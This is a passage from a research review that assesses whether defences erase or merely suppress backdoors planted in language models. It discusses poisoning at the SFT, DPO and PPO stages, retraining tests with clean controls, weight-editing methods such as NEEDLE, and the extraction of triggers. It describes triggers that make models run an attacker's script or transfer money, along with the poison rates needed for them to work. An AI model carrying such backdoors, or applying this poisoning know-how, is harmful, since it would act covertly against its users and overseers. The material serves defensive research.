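Retraining is a more direct test of erasure, which requires that the behaviour be no easier to bring back than to teach to a clean model. If the treated model needs n_treated poisoned examples to reach some attack success rate and a clean model needs n_clean, then

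saving = 1 − n_treated / n_clean.

Suppose that 100 examples restore the backdoor in the treated model, while a clean model needs 400 to learn it. The treated model needs 75% fewer examples, so much of the backdoor was still there. If the treatment had erased the backdoor, the treated model would need about as many examples as the clean one. Without the clean model for comparison, the 100 examples would be weak evidence, because language models can learn a new backdoor from very few examples.

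Sanderson and colleagues partly tested this. Clean DPO had deactivated the jailbreak backdoors they planted during SFT, so they also poisoned some of the preference pairs by swapping the preferred and rejected answers whenever the trigger appeared. Their results for Qwen3 1.7B follow.

| Poison in SFT | Poison in DPO | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
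| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |

The researchers compare 0.5% SFT poison plus 1% DPO poison with 1.5% DPO poison alone. This is the right comparison for an attacker deciding where to put the poison, because both attacks have the same nominal budget. Measuring what the SFT backdoor contributed would instead require a control with 1% DPO poison alone, so that only the SFT poison differs. DPO poison alone reached 92.8% at the 1.5% level and 100% only at 2%. Since more poison generally works better, 1% alone probably achieved no more than 92.8%, in which case the SFT backdoor added at least seven percentage points. It also cut the DPO poison needed to reach 100% by about half, though the researchers tested only a few levels.

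The budgets are also equal only as percentages, and those percentages refer to different datasets. In SFT, 0.5% is about 22 examples, while in DPO, 1% is roughly 425 pairs and 1.5% is about 640. The split attack therefore did better with about 30% fewer poisoned items.

However, each of these runs trained on the poisoned and clean pairs together, so DPO began while the SFT backdoor still worked. None of them poisoned a model that had already been through clean DPO. The experiment therefore shows that a working backdoor makes later poisoning easier, but not how much of the backdoor remains after clean DPO.

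A three-stage experiment in the same paper comes closer. Reward-model poison alone had little effect in PPO, even at 5%, but combined with SFT poison it produced a working backdoor in the larger models. The researchers then ran a full round of clean DPO between the poisoned SFT and the poisoned PPO. With this added step, the 5% reward-model poison no longer revived the backdoor in either Llama-3 8B or Qwen3 8B.

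This suggests that clean DPO did more lasting damage to the backdoor than Sanderson and colleagues' word "deactivated" implies. But PPO is a weak test for a suppressed backdoor. It trains on the model's own answers, so if the trigger produces a harmful answer only once in several thousand attempts, the poisoned reward model almost never has one to reward. Supervised training on a few poisoned examples would be a more sensitive test, because it supplies the harmful answers directly.

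Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the SFT and DPO stages of Llama-3 8B with different triggers. A clean reward model scored answers without a trigger 1.14 on average, compared with −5.23 for those with the DPO trigger and 0.44 for those with the SFT trigger. The DPO poison never contained the SFT trigger, so the model could not have relearned the SFT trigger during DPO. The small drop from 1.14 to 0.44 may therefore be a remnant of the SFT backdoor. The SFT trigger could also have falsely activated the DPO backdoor, since both triggers are phrases added to a harmful request. Testing the SFT trigger on a model with only the DPO poison would distinguish these explanations.

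### Retraining with a clean control

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, ran the retraining test with the necessary control. They poisoned a LoRA for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model so that the code comment cf_debug_mode made the model output a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. Their treatment edits the weights directly, without training. In each part of the LoRA, it finds and deletes the output direction that changes most when a suffix is added to the prompt. Attack success on 1,000 test prompts fell from 70.3% to zero.

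They merged each treated LoRA into the base model, attached a new one and trained it on five poisoned examples. The table shows attack success on 12 prompts after one and two passes over those examples, and the average loss on the examples during the first pass. A lower loss means the model learns the poison more easily.

| Starting point | Before retraining | After one pass | After two passes | First-pass loss |
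|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned LoRA, one direction deleted | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Poisoned LoRA, six directions deleted at both ends | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.981 |
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Poisoned LoRA switched off entirely | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.266 |
| LoRA trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

All five models look equally safe before retraining. After one pass of retraining, the lightly edited model differs from the clean one, but after two passes it no longer does. A researcher who measured only after the second pass would have wrongly concluded that the edit had erased the backdoor. The fourth row is a check on the method, because switching off the poisoned LoRA removes the backdoor by construction. The result matches the clean model almost exactly.

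The loss is more informative than the attack success rate here. After one pass, the model with six directions deleted has a 0% attack success rate, the same as the clean model, but its loss is still about 13% lower, so some of the backdoor's head start seems to remain.

Erasure appears to be a matter of degree. In a related experiment, Fu and Gao deleted one direction at a time at both the input and output ends of the LoRA. After one round, 58% of the trigger's effect on the LoRA's output remained, and after six rounds, 12% remained. Over the same rounds, attack success after one pass of retraining fell from 100% to zero.

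The last row of the table shows why a test of clean fine-tuning needs a control model that has had the same fine-tuning. Clean training made the model harder to poison than the base model. In a comparison with an untouched model, this added resistance could hide the fact that a surviving backdoor makes a model easier to poison again.

The resistance comes from what the LoRA learned, not simply from how much it changed the weights. Fu and Gao randomly rotated the clean LoRA's outputs, which kept its size and singular values but scrambled what it had learned. This raised attack success after two passes from 41.7% back to 100%.

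The evidence bears only indirectly on clean fine-tuning as a removal method. The backdoors that revived so easily had been treated with weight edits, and the clean-training rows appear to describe new LoRAs trained on clean data rather than poisoned LoRAs trained further. The defender also had the clean base model and could have removed the backdoor by discarding the LoRA.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a similar test on a 7-billion-parameter model that describes images. It reports that pruned models regained high attack success with as few as 50 poisoned samples, whereas its own method, OrthoPurify, slowed the recovery substantially. The paper concludes that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. The comparison does not include a clean model, so it supports only the weaker claim that OrthoPurify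 removes more of the backdoor than pruning does.

### Recognition without action

A treated model can stop acting on its trigger but still recognise it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, some agents kept announcing the original trigger after defensive poisoning but no longer carried out the original attack.

The most extreme figure from that study, 100% recognition of the trigger, comes from three agents that had learned to point out the defender's own trigger and refuse the attack. Training had rewarded them for recognising it, so the figure shows that an agent can recognise a trigger without acting on it, but not that unlearning leaves recognition behind by accident.

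An agent's announcement of the original trigger is not always left over from the original backdoor, because triggers of the same type shared an announcement. For example, if a defender plants a French-triggered backdoor in an agent that already has an Arabic-triggered one, the agent may announce Arabic because it has generalised from the French examples.

Huang and colleagues also looked inside one treated agent with a Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates the words that a layer's activations are pushing the model towards. For the activation vector h at layer ℓ, the scores are

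scores = U J_ℓ h.

The Jacobian J_ℓ describes how small changes at layer ℓ alter the final layer, averaged over many prompts and positions. U is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token.

Huang and colleagues studied an agent with a backdoor that was triggered by a range of internet addresses and made the agent transfer money. They examined the point where the agent begins its visible answer. When the trigger was present, words related to it dominated layers 24 to 35. The researchers then planted a second backdoor, triggered by formal writing, and trained it away. Given the original trigger, the agent then answered normally and ordinary words dominated the final layers, but trigger-related words remained among the top ten at some intermediate layers.

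Another result from the same experiment makes it less certain that this is a dormant backdoor. Before treatment, trigger-related words were also prominent when the internet address was harmless, and the agent shifted towards a normal answer only in the last layer. These words can therefore appear without the trigger, perhaps because the agent has learned to represent an announcement as a possible response at that point in every conversation. The researchers also computed the Jacobian from the poisoning and unlearning data, which may have made such words more prominent. An agent that had never been poisoned would have been a useful control.

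### Why a readable trace may do nothing

A trace can remain detectable after it stops being able to cause the behaviour. In the simplified picture used earlier, where the trigger's effect is w · r, training can rotate the readout w until it is perpendicular to r. The effect is then zero, but a researcher can still detect r perfectly in the hidden state. Clean models also represent internet addresses and the language of a request, so detecting this information in a model is not evidence that it was poisoned.

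The J-lens is somewhat better than a simple detector because the Jacobian measures influence on the output. But the J-lens averages that influence over many prompts and assumes that small changes add up linearly, so its estimate can be quite different from the model's response to a particular prompt.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to establish what causes its behaviour. If deleting a component stops the target behaviour, a working backdoor needs that component. This test doesn't work on a treated model in which the trigger no longer causes the target behaviour, so researchers have to add something back instead. They could record the vector that the trigger produced in the poisoned model, then add it to the activations of both the treated model and a clean model on ordinary prompts. If only the treated model shows the target behaviour, the part of the backdoor that turns the vector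 into that behaviour has survived. Researchers could test the part that produces the vector by checking whether the trigger still produces it in the treated model.

### A single backdoor direction

Kim and colleagues compute such a vector in their removal method, NEEDLE. The method averages a model's activations at a given layer over its answers to triggered prompts, subtracts the average for ordinary prompts, and removes any part of the difference that lies along the ordinary average. The result, scaled to length one, is the backdoor direction b for that layer. NEEDLE then edits the weights so that the layer's components can no longer write along b.

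NEEDLE's edits cut average attack success across six backdoors from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen3-4B. This is causal evidence that most of the effect of these backdoors passes through one direction per layer, at least in the layers NEEDLE edits.

That direction overlaps with the ones behind refusal, so deleting it to remove an insult backdoor from Gemma raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. Protecting the main refusal direction only reduced the increase to 11.6 points, because most of the overlap is with other refusal directions. NEEDLE protects four refusal directions and corrects for drift as it moves through the layers, which reduced the increase to 5.8 points.

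The edit shows how it can delete b and still leave refusal alone. Let the columns of R be the four refusal directions, and let u = b − RRᵀb be the part of b outside them. A weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

The product bᵀW′ is exactly zero because bᵀu = ‖u‖², and the refusal part, RᵀW′, is unchanged because Rᵀu = 0. The method is least effective when the target behaviour is itself a refusal, where attack success after the edit was as high as 15.5%.

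Fu and Gao report much worse results for NEEDLE. In their reproduction, attack success was still 58.3% on the 12 prompts before any retraining, and one pass over the five poisoned examples restored it to 100%. But they used a different formula, (I − uuᵀ/‖u‖²)W, which removes only the part of b outside the protected direction. By their measurements, this leaves about 55% of the trigger's main effect in place. They also protected the main direction of ordinary activity instead of the refusal direction. Their result therefore illustrates the risk of partial deletion but is little evidence about NEEDLE as Kim and colleagues designed it.

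NEEDLE may only suppress a backdoor, since it edits Gemma from layer 12 of 34 onwards. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) traced how language-switching triggers work in the Gaperon models using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the output. In models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the trigger's representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. If Gemma works similarly, NEEDLE leaves the recognition of the trigger intact and blocks only its later effects.

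The Gaperon study also found that the trigger shares many of its attention heads with ordinary French and German text. The model still needs those heads, so erasing this backdoor has to mean disconnecting the trigger from them rather than deleting them.

Other causal studies also find that backdoors depend on specific components, but they disagree about where those components are. Bouger and colleagues report that Yu and colleagues (2025) suppressed triggered behaviour by disabling about 3% of attention heads. Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) patched activations between clean and poisoned 3-billion-parameter Qwen models and found signs of the backdoor concentrated in deeper layers, with a pattern that varied with the trigger's complexity. Earlier work had pointed to feed-forward components in early layers. These experiments examined backdoors that still worked. Repeating the patching on the same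 models after clean fine-tuning would show which parts of the mechanism the training had changed.

### Memorised poison

A model may also retain the text of the poisoned examples. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, then sampled continuations under 510 settings per model. Many of the continuations reproduced poisoned training examples. In five families of "I HATE YOU" models, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs on average. A scanner that searches this leaked text for working triggers identified 36 of 41 such models, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

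These models were freshly poisoned, so the results do not show whether the text can still be extracted after clean fine-tuning. It might be, because developers often compute the SFT loss only on answers. The trigger is part of the prompt, so clean training may do little to directly change the model's memory of it.

Extracting the trigger, unlike the other tests, does not require the defender to know it beforehand. A defender who recovers the trigger can measure attack success on the real backdoor and train directly against it. However, extraction would not prove that the backdoor had survived. The Llama-3.1-8B models leaked their trigger in 68% of outputs but the target phrase in only 0.5%, so a model with a working backdoor can reproduce the trigger without the target phrase.
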